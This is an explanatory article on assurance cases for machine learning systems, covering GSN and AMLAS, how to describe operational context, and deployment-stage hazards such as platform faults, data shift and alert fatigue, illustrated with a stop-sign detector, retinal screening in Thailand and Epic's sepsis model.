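# Assurance cases for machine learning systems: operational context and deployment-stage hazards

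## Assurance cases and the machine learning lifecycle

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety. The practice is older than modern machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one.

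Machine learning makes it harder to argue that a system is safe in its setting. Developers train and test a model on data gathered beforehand, and the model is then installed in a vehicle or a hospital, connected to other equipment and relied on for its output. Its safety there depends on the operational context, which is everything outside the model that bears on the safety claim, from the weather to the people who run the machine. Paterson and colleagues, working mostly at the University of York, devised a method for building safety cases for machine learning components, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Their worked example is a detector that finds stop signs in images from a self-driving car's camera.

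### Claims, evidence and hazards

Published definitions of an assurance case differ slightly. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by members of a British club of safety engineers, describes a convincing argument, supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will do what it is meant to do "for a defined application in a defined environment". NIST's *assurance case* glossary entry, which takes its wording from a 2019 international standard, adds that the case must be auditable and its assumptions explicit. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) replaced that standard in December 2025 and still treats claims, and the argument and evidence that support them, as the essential concepts.

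A claim is a true-or-false statement that the author of the case asserts. Evidence is what the author offers to support it, such as test results or design review records. Context, such as a description of the roads on which a car will drive, sets the scope of a claim. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and the claim holds only if the assumption is true.

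A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in its surroundings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines the term more broadly, as any item, event, activity or situation that could cause injury or damage property or the environment, though it also describes a hazard as an intermediate state. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

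If the detector misses a stop sign, the Ministry of Defence would call the miss a failure mode, meaning an unintended behaviour that could be hazardous once the component is part of a larger system. The hazard is a car heading into a junction without braking. A collision would be the accident, and the injuries would be the harm. On a closed test track with no other traffic, the same miss carries almost no risk.

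The Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system can still carry some risk. It requires its staff and contractors to reduce risks to life to a level that is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which involves weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. A safety case is therefore an argument that a system is safe enough, and someone with the authority to do so has to accept or reject it.

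### Drawing the argument

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so many engineers draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, has six kinds of element. A goal contains a claim, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. A strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. The other three are contexts, assumptions and justifications. A justification gives the reason for a choice. Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. "Supported by" leads from a goal to the goals or evidence beneath it, sometimes through a strategy, while "in context of" leads sideways to a context, assumption or justification.

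Five nodes are enough for a small argument about the stop-sign detector:

- G1 (goal): The detector meets its stop-sign safety requirement on the roads described in C1.
- C1 (context of G1): Description of the roads, weather and speeds in which the car will operate.
- A1 (assumption of G1): The vehicle's safety analysis has set the right requirement for the detector.
- G2 (goal supporting G1): The detector correctly locates stop signs within 80 metres in at least 95% of the relevant test frames.
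- Sn1 (solution supporting G2): Test results.

The 80 metres and the 95% come from Paterson and colleagues' example. In GSN, the arrow from G1 to G2 means that G2, if true, is enough to establish G1. G2 is not enough here, because nothing in the diagram connects the collection of images in G2 to the roads in G1. A competent reviewer would ask for at least two more goals, one stating that the test images resemble what the car's camera will record, and another stating that the model behaves the same on the car's computer as it did in the laboratory.

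GSN makes such a gap easier to find but does not prevent an author from leaving one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that the notation only documents an argument someone has asserted, and that using it does not make the argument true.

The two side nodes, C1 and A1, can also be wrong without any change in the test results. If C1 describes the wrong roads, G1 may be true for those roads but give no assurance about the roads the car uses. If A1 is false, the car can be dangerous even when the detector meets its requirement.

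### Why "this model is safe" is incomplete

The Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a valid case that a product, service or system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". The *safety case* (2023) entry in the automated vehicle vocabulary from BSI, the British standards body, ends in almost the same way. Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety claims from claims about performance or reliability because a safety claim makes sense only with respect to the host system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards present there. Without that context, a reader cannot tell what would make "the detector is safe" false, whereas "the detector finds 95% of the signs in this data set" needs no further explanation.

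The 80-metre detection requirement, for example, depends on assumptions about the car's top speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road, as Paterson and colleagues note. A car that slows at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. With gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, that is about 30 metres from 30 miles per hour and about 120 metres from 60. A detector that reliably finds signs only up to 80 metres away therefore leaves plenty of room to stop on a 30 mph road but too little on a 60 mph road, even though the model and its test score are the same on both.

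Location can matter as much as speed. Paterson and colleagues describe a motorway junction with a sign meant only for drivers who are turning off. As a car approaches, its detector recognises the sign but slightly misjudges its position, so the car stops abruptly on the main carriageway. In a quiet car park, an error of the same size might cause only an unnecessary pause.

A safety case therefore does not automatically carry over when a model is deployed in a new setting. According to guidance to the British defence standard, reproduced in the engineering standards catalogue GlobalSpec, if the application or operating conditions change, nobody can directly infer that the system will be tolerably safe in the new situation, and any such change calls for a review. Under Ministry of Defence procedures, the buyers of a piece of equipment commonly have a safety case for it, and those who later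 operate it reassess safety in their own circumstances, with a separate operating safety case where there are differences.

A fuller claim about the detector would specify the vehicle and its computer, the roads, the weather and the maximum speed. Developers of automated driving systems often record these as an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work.

### Training, validation and test data

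Most of the evidence about a model comes from data, which are divided into sets with confusing names. To build the detector, developers collect images in which people have marked every stop sign. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which measures the gap between its outputs and those marks. Developers hold back some images as validation data and repeatedly check the model against them to tune the training. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, point out that software engineers use "validation" to mean an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. Test data are images that play no part in training, and the model's performance on them estimates how well it generalises to new inputs. AMLAS has two such sets. The development team uses internal test data to assess and choose among candidate models.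 A model is tested on the second set, the verification data, only after the team considers it fit for release. People independent of the development should collect and manage the verification data, because otherwise information about the test images can leak into development and inflate the score. Verification data also lean towards hard but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

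### Two ways of dividing up the work

Data scientists had a standard process for organising projects well before anyone wrote a safety case for a neural network. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), written for a consortium of four companies that included DaimlerChrysler and SPSS, divides a data mining project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Teams work through the phases in order but return to earlier ones when they find a problem.

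In the business understanding phase, a team decides what the project is for and what would count as success. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, give the example of a factory that wants a model to take over a quality check with a manual failure rate of 3%. The business criterion is a failure rate below 3%, which the team translates into a model accuracy above 97%. Studer and colleagues warn that teams that neglect this phase can put much effort into answering the wrong question.

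Studer and colleagues also found CRISP-DM inadequate for models that stay in service. Data mining extracts patterns from a body of data, whereas a deployed model makes decisions about new data for months or years, and its performance declines if its surroundings change. Their process, CRISP-ML(Q), therefore adds a phase for monitoring and maintenance. It also merges the business understanding and data understanding phases, because the available data often change which goals are realistic.

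CRISP-ML(Q) is not a safety method. Studer and colleagues state that they did not design its processes and quality measures for safety-critical systems, which might need different or additional ones. Its three kinds of success criteria are business, machine learning and economic, and none of these in itself sets a limit on harm.

AMLAS starts from harm. The original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) already had the division that the method keeps today, with one part of the argument about the development of the component and another about its deployment. The work itself falls into six stages, each with a GSN template that the team fills in:

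1. Safety assurance scoping: the team describes the component, its host system and its environment, and identifies the safety requirements that fall to the component.
2. Requirements assurance: the team turns these into requirements that it can measure on a model.
3. Data management assurance: the team specifies, gathers and checks the data sets.
4. Model learning assurance: developers train candidate models and select one.
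5. Model verification assurance: the team checks the selected model against the verification data, and sometimes by mathematical proof.
6. Model deployment assurance: the team integrates the model into the host system and argues that it still meets the safety requirements there.

Safety engineers can carry out these stages alongside ordinary development, so a company can use both AMLAS and a process such as CRISP-DM. Their stages correspond roughly as follows.

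| CRISP-DM | CRISP-ML(Q) | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | Business and data understanding | 1. Scoping; 2. Requirements |
| Data understanding | Business and data understanding | 3. Data management |
| Data preparation | Data preparation | 3. Data management |
| Modelling | Modelling | 4. Model learning |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | 5. Model verification |
| Deployment | Deployment | 6. Model deployment |
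| No separate phase | Monitoring and maintenance | 6. Model deployment, which includes monitoring |

AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. Researchers, including some who devised the method, have applied it to pedestrian emergency braking, a wildfire alert system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues regard the published applications as some evidence that the method is usable, but they are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case.

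The first row of the table needs the most care because AMLAS does not use the term "business understanding", and its scoping and requirements stages, which do the corresponding safety work, start later. During business understanding, a company that plans a driverless car service decides which towns to serve, with what vehicle and at what speeds. By the time scoping starts, those decisions have usually shaped the description of the environment, and the vehicle's own hazard analysis has produced the safety requirements. AMLAS explicitly assumes that this analysis is correct, an assumption much like A1 in the small example. Testing the model against its requirements cannot reveal that the requirements were wrong, which is one reason Paterson and colleagues advise combining AMLAS with guidance on the safety of the whole system.

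## What counts as the operational context

The operational context is everything outside the trained model that a safety claim depends on. For the stop-sign detector, this includes the camera that supplies its images and the vehicle's brakes. An engineer can check whether a component belongs to the context by imagining a change to it while the model stays the same. If the change could make the safety claim false, the component is part of the context. The camera lens therefore belongs, because a scratch on it could make the claim false, but the seat covers don't, because replacing them could not.

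The word "context" has other technical meanings. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*, points out that a context node in GSN may define a term or refer to a list of hazards instead of describing where a system operates. Martínez-Plumed, Contreras-Ochando and colleagues (2017), in *Context Aware Standard Process for Data Mining*, extended CRISP-DM to handle changes of context, which for them include changes in costs and in the data distribution.

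### The four parts

The physical environment of a self-driving car includes the road layout, the weather, the light, other road users and the state of the signs.

The host system is the equipment and software around the model. In Paterson and colleagues' example, software adjusts and resizes each camera image before the detector receives it. The detector's output then goes to a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. The database has limited capacity, so it has to merge or discard some objects, and the car could therefore drive past a sign that the detector had found correctly.

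Users and procedures are the people who operate, supervise, maintain or rely on the system, and the instructions they follow. A driverless taxi has passengers, remote staff who help when it gets stuck and technicians who clean its cameras. The organisation is the company or public body that runs the system. Its managers decide which streets the cars serve, how soon to install a software update and who can take a car off the road. If they have the cameras cleaned weekly instead of daily, the detector will receive worse images, even though the model is unchanged.

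The AMLAS scoping template has four context nodes: the operating environment, the system and its architecture, the component, and the safety requirements assigned to the component. Users and the organisation have no node of their own, so a team has to remember to cover them in one of the other descriptions. Elsewhere, Paterson and colleagues say that a model may need to tolerate differences among the people who work with a system, and they recommend watching for organisational changes after release. They also note that people in healthcare rarely define the boundaries between systems, services and care pathways. In a hospital, it may therefore be hard to tell where the host system ends.

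### Design domain, application scope, intended use and profile

Several established terms describe some of the operational context, and they are easy to confuse.

| Term | What it describes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions in which an automated system should work | Public roads in one town, up to 30 mph, day and night, no snow |
| Target application scope | The task and conditions for which a team builds and tests a model | Finding stop signs in front-camera images from those roads |
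| Intended use | In medical device law, the purpose for which the manufacturer offers a device | Helping radiologists find nodules in chest scans of adults |
| Operational profile | How often each situation occurs in actual use | Rain in 12% of driving hours, 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles |

The ODD applies to the whole vehicle, whereas the target application scope applies to one model inside it. The two can differ. If the ODD includes night driving but the data scientists built the detector for daylight, the car needs some other way to find signs after dark.

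Intended use mainly concerns a device's purpose. A manufacturer expresses it through, for example, the label and instructions, but a doctor may still use the device for something else. Graydon includes a similar element in an argument that an insulin pump is safe for "routine use", defined as use according to the user's guide to treat the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. This definition specifies which use the argument covers but doesn't establish that patients follow the guide.

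Developers can make a safety claim easier to support by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), but reviewers may consider the claim too narrow to justify approving the system. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a claim that a system is safe on Tuesdays. Some AI systems, such as general-purpose chatbots, have no ODD to narrow.

An ODD specifies which conditions are allowed, and an operational profile adds how common they are. If *D* is the set of conditions in the ODD, a profile gives each condition *x* in *D* a frequency *p*(*x*), and the frequencies add up to 1. These frequencies can change a lot even if every trip stays inside *D*.

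Such a change can matter even if the model performs equally well everywhere. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which engineers could base on the record of a careful and competent human driver. To turn this into a limit for the detector, they need to know how many signs the car will pass. If the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes 200 in that distance, the detector may miss one sign in 200. If the company later moves its cars to a district of the same town with 1,000 signs per 1,000 miles, the same miss rate produces about five missed signs, five times as many as the safety analysis allows, even though the cars are still inside their ODD and the test results still stand. A change of profile can also raise the error rate if difficult conditions become more common.

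### The context as declared, as tested and as met in use

The declared context is what the safety case describes. The tested context is the conditions that the test data and test equipment represent. The actual context is where the system operates after release, and it may differ from both. Test results are direct evidence only about the tested context, so the safety case needs an argument that the other two are close enough to it.

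Paterson and colleagues' worked example has a gap of this kind. The car is meant for UK roads, and one data requirement is that any road signs in the images be ones found there, but the images come from Germany. They propose removing the images with irrelevant signs, but this doesn't address the signs' surroundings. Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so a sign beside the driver's lane will usually be on the opposite side of the image. The camera also differs from the one on the car, which they justify by saying that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a test on some British images from the car's own camera.

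Fog is a less obvious case. Paterson and colleagues describe adding artificial fog to test images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, which happens at a fog level of 0.5 in their illustrative graph. They say that if this is more fog than the car will meet in normal operation, the team may argue that the detector is robust enough. The test doesn't measure how foggy the roads get, so the team also needs local visibility records and a way to convert visibility in metres to the test's fog scale.

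A declared context can also be accurate at release and become wrong later. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a company that builds fraud detectors around known types of fraud while criminals keep inventing new ones. They argue that teams need to anticipate changes in context in every phase of a project, from understanding the domain to deployment. They warn that, in the worst case, an unforeseen change forces a team to start a new project from scratch.

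### What a context node does not prove

In GSN, a context node sets the scope for a goal and for the whole argument beneath it. The author stipulates the context, and the basic notation does not require evidence for it. Readers can easily misunderstand what the author has committed to.

Graydon describes a goal stating that a control system is acceptably safe, with a context node that refers to the system's definition. The node has at least three possible meanings. It could be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, which someone would have to check. It could identify the system under discussion, which is neither true nor false. Or it could direct the reader to a document for further details, with no clear effect on the argument.

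The confusion can leave a hazard unexamined. Graydon imagines a reviewer who thinks the description of the operating context only sets the scope of the argument and so does not check it. Another person finds a statement in the same document about how people will use the system and assumes that the reviewers have confirmed it, although nobody has.

Graydon's solution is to use context nodes only to explain terms. A reader should be able to replace each term with its explanation and get the same argument, and anything that has to be true should be a goal with its own support. In Graydon's revised version of the insulin pump argument, for example, "the hazard log contains all credible hazards" becomes a separate goal. This makes the argument longer, which Graydon accepts for the sake of clarity. SCSC, the club whose members wrote the GSN standard, draws a related distinction when it translates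 GSN into a common data format for assurance cases. It turns an assumption into a claim marked "assumed" and a context into a more general object called an argument asset.

The 2021 GSN standard does not limit context nodes in the way Graydon proposed, but it lets authors attach a separate confidence argument to a context node, or to the arrow leading to it, to explain why readers should trust the context. Paterson and colleagues say such arguments may be appropriate for each of the context documents in AMLAS, but omit them from their templates to keep the diagrams clear. A team that only fills in the templates will therefore have no explicit support for its context.

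Whichever notation a team prefers, it needs to support three claims about the context:

- The description is complete: it covers every condition that could affect whether the system is safe.
- The description is accurate: the roads, equipment, people and procedures are as the documents describe them.
- The system will stay within the description, or will handle any departure safely.

These claims need different evidence. To check that the description is accurate, a team can survey the roads, consult weather records and inspect the vehicles. To keep a car within the described conditions, engineers can limit its speed and program the boundary of the permitted area into its map, and staff can recall the fleet when forecasters expect snow.

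An earlier insulin pump argument, which Graydon reproduces, shows how a team might support the third claim. One doubt was that patients might alter the pump in ways its designers had not foreseen. The first response was that patients are generally responsible and that there were no reports of tampering. The second was that automatic checks in the pump would very probably reveal any tampering. The second response is stronger because the first depends on patients reporting their own misuse.

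### Counting the conditions

Completeness is the hardest of the three to support, even for a single component. Paterson and colleagues list six features of the environment that could affect the stop-sign detector and divide each into a few levels.

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
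| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage | None, minor, severe | 3 |

The detector has to reach its required score across all these ranges, and the team has to obtain images for each viable combination of features. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If the team decides that glare cannot occur in the dark, it can remove 432 of them as not viable, leaving 1,296. At 100 images for each, it would still need 129,600 images, many showing rare weather. In the worked example, the collection has too few images with heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

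Covering every pair of levels, such as high fog with severe damage, takes fewer images. There are only 183 pairs, and a single image covers 15 of them. However, a collection that includes every pair can still lack a particular combination of three, such as the verification data's partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

The levels are also coarse. A branch across the bottom of a sign and a sticker over the word "stop" might both count as 50% obscuration, but they could affect the detector very differently.

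A larger problem is that the list may omit a feature. The table does not include falling snow, dirt on the lens, or a stop sign held by a road worker. Adding one feature with four levels would increase the number of combinations from 1,728 to 6,912. Without that feature, a team could collect images for all 1,728 combinations and correctly report 100% coverage without any images of snow.

Paterson and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They say that the safety argument has to justify the choice of features, and that how to assure that an ODD is complete is still being researched. They advise safety engineers and machine learning developers to work out the context together, with experts in the field setting the range of each feature. The claim of completeness therefore depends largely on expert judgement, so a reviewer will want to know who the experts were and how they looked for omissions.

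### Can anyone fully describe an open environment?

Some engineers would say that better experts cannot solve the problem. A public road is an open context, in which new things keep happening. *Safe AI* (2022) describes such environments as containing edge cases that were previously unknown or even unknowable. If so, no team can show that its description is complete, and every claim that relies on the description is open to doubt.

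The difficulty also affects the requirements engineers write for the system. A semantic gap is a difference between what people want a system to do and what they have managed to specify. For example, people want a car to obey a stop sign in a road worker's hand and ignore one lying on the back of a lorry, as a sensible driver would. A requirement to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames does not distinguish between the two. According to *Safe AI*, these gaps arise partly because the inputs are complex and unpredictable, and they lead to inadequate criteria for acceptable safety and less confidence that a safety case reflects how safe the system is.

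This doubt about whether the argument and evidence justify the claim is called assurance uncertainty. It differs from a model's uncertainty about a particular image. A detector may assign high confidence to every sign in its test set, but the safety case is still weak if nobody knows how well the test set represents the road.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, accept that the assurance of autonomous AI systems has gaps compared with that of conventional safety-critical systems. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in the arguments and identify extensions to conventional methods. They conclude that, together, the extensions "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. Two techniques, causal models of the environment and arguments with explicitly stated uncertainty, seem particularly relevant to an open context.

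A causal model represents how conditions in the environment lead to errors. Low sun, fog and faded paint can all reduce the contrast between a sign and its background, and low contrast can cause the detector to miss the sign. A team that knows this can test the detector over a wide range of contrast without listing everything that might reduce it. If smoke from a wildfire then drifts across the road, the tests may already cover its effect, even if nobody thought of smoke. A complete list of conditions therefore matters less, but only for causes that act in a way the team has modelled. Contrast tests would not cover a road worker's sign that is perfectly sharp but hard to interpret. The team also needs evidence that the causal model is correct.

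A team can state its uncertainty by estimating how often the system will meet relevant conditions missing from the description, rather than claiming that the description is complete. Suppose that cars with safety drivers cover 30,000 miles without meeting any such condition. If these encounters occur independently and at a constant rate, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 30,000 miles, or one in 10,000. A reviewer can examine this claim, and it is more honest than a claim of completeness. It holds only if the future operational profile resembles that of the trial and the safety drivers would have recognised a new condition when they met one. Even one encounter per 10,000 miles would mean 100 such encounters a week for a fleet that drives a million miles a week.

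The objection therefore rules out a claim of absolute completeness, but a safety case only has to show that the risk is tolerable. The more serious limitation is that a low rate of surprises does not indicate how dangerous the next one will be. To judge that, a team has to rely on how the car responds to unfamiliar conditions and where the company lets it drive. A fleet that keeps to 20 mph streets will still meet things that nobody described, but its cars will have more time to stop and will usually do less damage if they hit something.

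## Deployment-stage hazards and their causes

A deployment-stage hazard is a hazard with at least one necessary cause that is present only once people have installed the model, connected it to other equipment and begun to use it. Suppose the stop-sign detector works well in the laboratory, but the car's computer takes so long to process each image that the car brakes too late. The slow computer is a necessary cause of the hazard, and it was absent from the laboratory tests, which all ran on a faster machine.

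This definition should count only causes of the unsafe behaviour itself, such as the slow computer. A lorry crossing the junction makes late braking dangerous but doesn't cause it. If the presence of traffic counted as a cause, every hazard would be a deployment-stage hazard, because a detector can't hurt anyone until somebody puts it in a moving car.

A training fault is already in the model at release, and use only reveals it. If the people who labelled the training images for a sign detector skipped every sign with graffiti on it, the detector may learn to ignore such signs. This fault would appear on any computer, and a laboratory test with correctly labelled images would show it.

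After an incident, engineers can run the detector on the car's recorded images in the laboratory. If it finds the sign it missed on the road, the car's equipment probably caused the failure. If it misses the sign again, they still have to work out whether the detector was poorly trained or the car had met something outside its intended conditions.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car industry standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It covers risks from two kinds of "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what engineers asked the system to do. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit on how well the system does it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates the difference with an object detector. The specification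 is insufficient if engineers choose a detection range that is too short for the intended roads, and the performance is insufficient if the detector misses too many obstacles within its range.

An insufficiency can stay latent for years. It leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition occurs, either in the surroundings or in the way people use the car. For the stop-sign detector, the insufficiency might be poor performance in glare, the triggering condition a low sun, and the hazardous behaviour the car's failure to brake.

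A single missed image rarely causes a hazard. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a car can make up for a momentary miss by braking harder afterwards, but not for a persistent one. At 30 miles per hour, a car that needs 30 metres to stop and can detect signs from 80 metres has about 50 metres, or 3.7 seconds, to find the sign. At ten images a second, that gives it 37 images. A detector that missed 5% of images at random would practically never miss all 37. But glare and fog make misses cluster, so the detector may fail on every image during an approach.

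According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that the standard defines hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency in terms of "hazardous behaviour", then explains that phrase using those same terms. A team that uses the standard therefore needs its own criterion for hazardous behaviour, for example that the car must never enter a stop-controlled junction without stopping first.

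ISO 21448 also covers only some deployment-stage hazards. It includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver thinking the automation is on when it is off, an example from the standard's 2021 draft. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and faults covered by ISO 26262, an older standard for malfunctioning electronics and software. An error in a software library would normally fall under ISO 26262, so a carmaker needs both standards.

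Many cases are both training faults and deployment-stage hazards. If a car's model was trained on few foggy images and misses a sign in fog, the weakness existed before release, and testing on more foggy images would have revealed it. But the miss also required fog during operation. Similarly, ISO's draft acknowledges that readers could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults (faults built into a design), although the measures against them differ.

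For a safety case, a full list of causes matters more than the label, because each cause suggests a different remedy. The company could train the detector on more fog or keep its cars off the road when visibility is poor. A strict division can even do harm if the modelling team treats fog as an operations problem while the operations staff assume the modelling team has tested for it.

### A changed platform

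Deployment-stage causes fall into five main groups: a changed platform, changed inputs, the way people use the output, feedback, and change over time.

Before release, engineers often compress a trained model by storing its numbers less precisely, or move it to a different chip with different software libraries. Either step can slightly alter the results of the model's calculations. This rarely matters, but it can change which output the model selects when two have nearly equal scores. The new software may also contain errors.

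Anthropic runs its Claude language models on three makes of chip and aims to give users the same quality on each. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software that serves the models made some responses worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, attributes the problem to these faults alone.

A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. About 30% of users of Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people had many bad responses while others noticed nothing.

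A separate configuration mistake on servers with Google's chips occasionally caused the model to assign a high probability to text that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The most obscure fault affected how Claude chooses its words. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. The probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Rewriting the code to fix this exposed an error in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong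 results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company describes worse answers but no injuries. A stray Thai word is a nuisance in a chat, but a wrong token could be dangerous in a program that sends unchecked commands to a machine.

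### Changed inputs

A model can also run exactly as intended and receive different data. Let *x* be an input, such as an image, and *y* the correct answer. The data in use follow a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which can differ from the distribution of the training and test data in several ways:

- **Covariate shift:** P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) does not. The car meets more rain, but a given image still calls for the same answer.
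- **Label shift:** P(*y*) changes but P(*x* | *y*) does not. The car moves to a district with more stop signs, which look the same as before.
- **Concept shift:** P(*y* | *x*) changes. A new law requires cars to obey the stop sign on a school bus, so images that once counted as "no sign" now need the opposite answer.

Covariate shift does damage when the model handles the new inputs badly. Label shift can matter even if the model still recognises each class as well as before. For example, suppose a medical alarm goes off for 60% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. If 7% of patients have the disease, about 31% of alarms are correct. If only 2% have it, about 11% are correct, and staff have more reason to distrust the alarm. Concept shift can be the hardest to notice, because the inputs may look the same as before even though the correct answers have changed. The team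 has to collect new labels to detect it.

A well-known early case of covariate shift comes from Thailand, where Google tried out a model that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Beede, the lead researcher, says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the visits took place over eight months, alongside a study of the model's performance.

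Developers had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than 20% of the images, according to *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The system also had to upload each image over the internet. One nurse, quoted by *MIT Technology Review*, said staff had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

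Rejecting a blurred image is a sensible precaution, not a misdiagnosis, but in these clinics it sent many people on an extra journey, and anyone who could not make it might go without a diagnosis. The researchers responded by changing the procedure rather than the model. Beede reports that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, instead of referring every such patient automatically.

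The later results were better. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study is evidence only for the model under close supervision. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, still listed slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators as obstacles without validated solutions.

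### The way people use the output

Many models only give advice, and people decide whether to read it, believe it and act on it. If most alarms are false, hospital staff may start to ignore the true ones. If they trust the model too much, they may stop checking for themselves. A model can therefore be useful in one hospital and useless in another even if its predictions are equally accurate in both.

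The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

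The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so doctors clearly needed the alert in about one of every 38 alerted stays. The researchers expected so many alerts to cause alert fatigue. They assessed this by comparing alerting strategies, which provides only indirect evidence of how staff behave.

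Part of this problem began before deployment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. On that account, Epic chose an unsuitable target before any hospital used the model. The hazard arose when hospitals relied on the model's scores for a clinical purpose that the target did not represent well.

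Results from later studies of the original model varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and obtained 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, according to the company, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version in live use at four American health systems, across 227,091 patient encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. It performed better than the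 original at all four, but the results varied widely.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

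A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could make a serious mistake. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share and would catch fewer at 37. These differences remained even though each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients.

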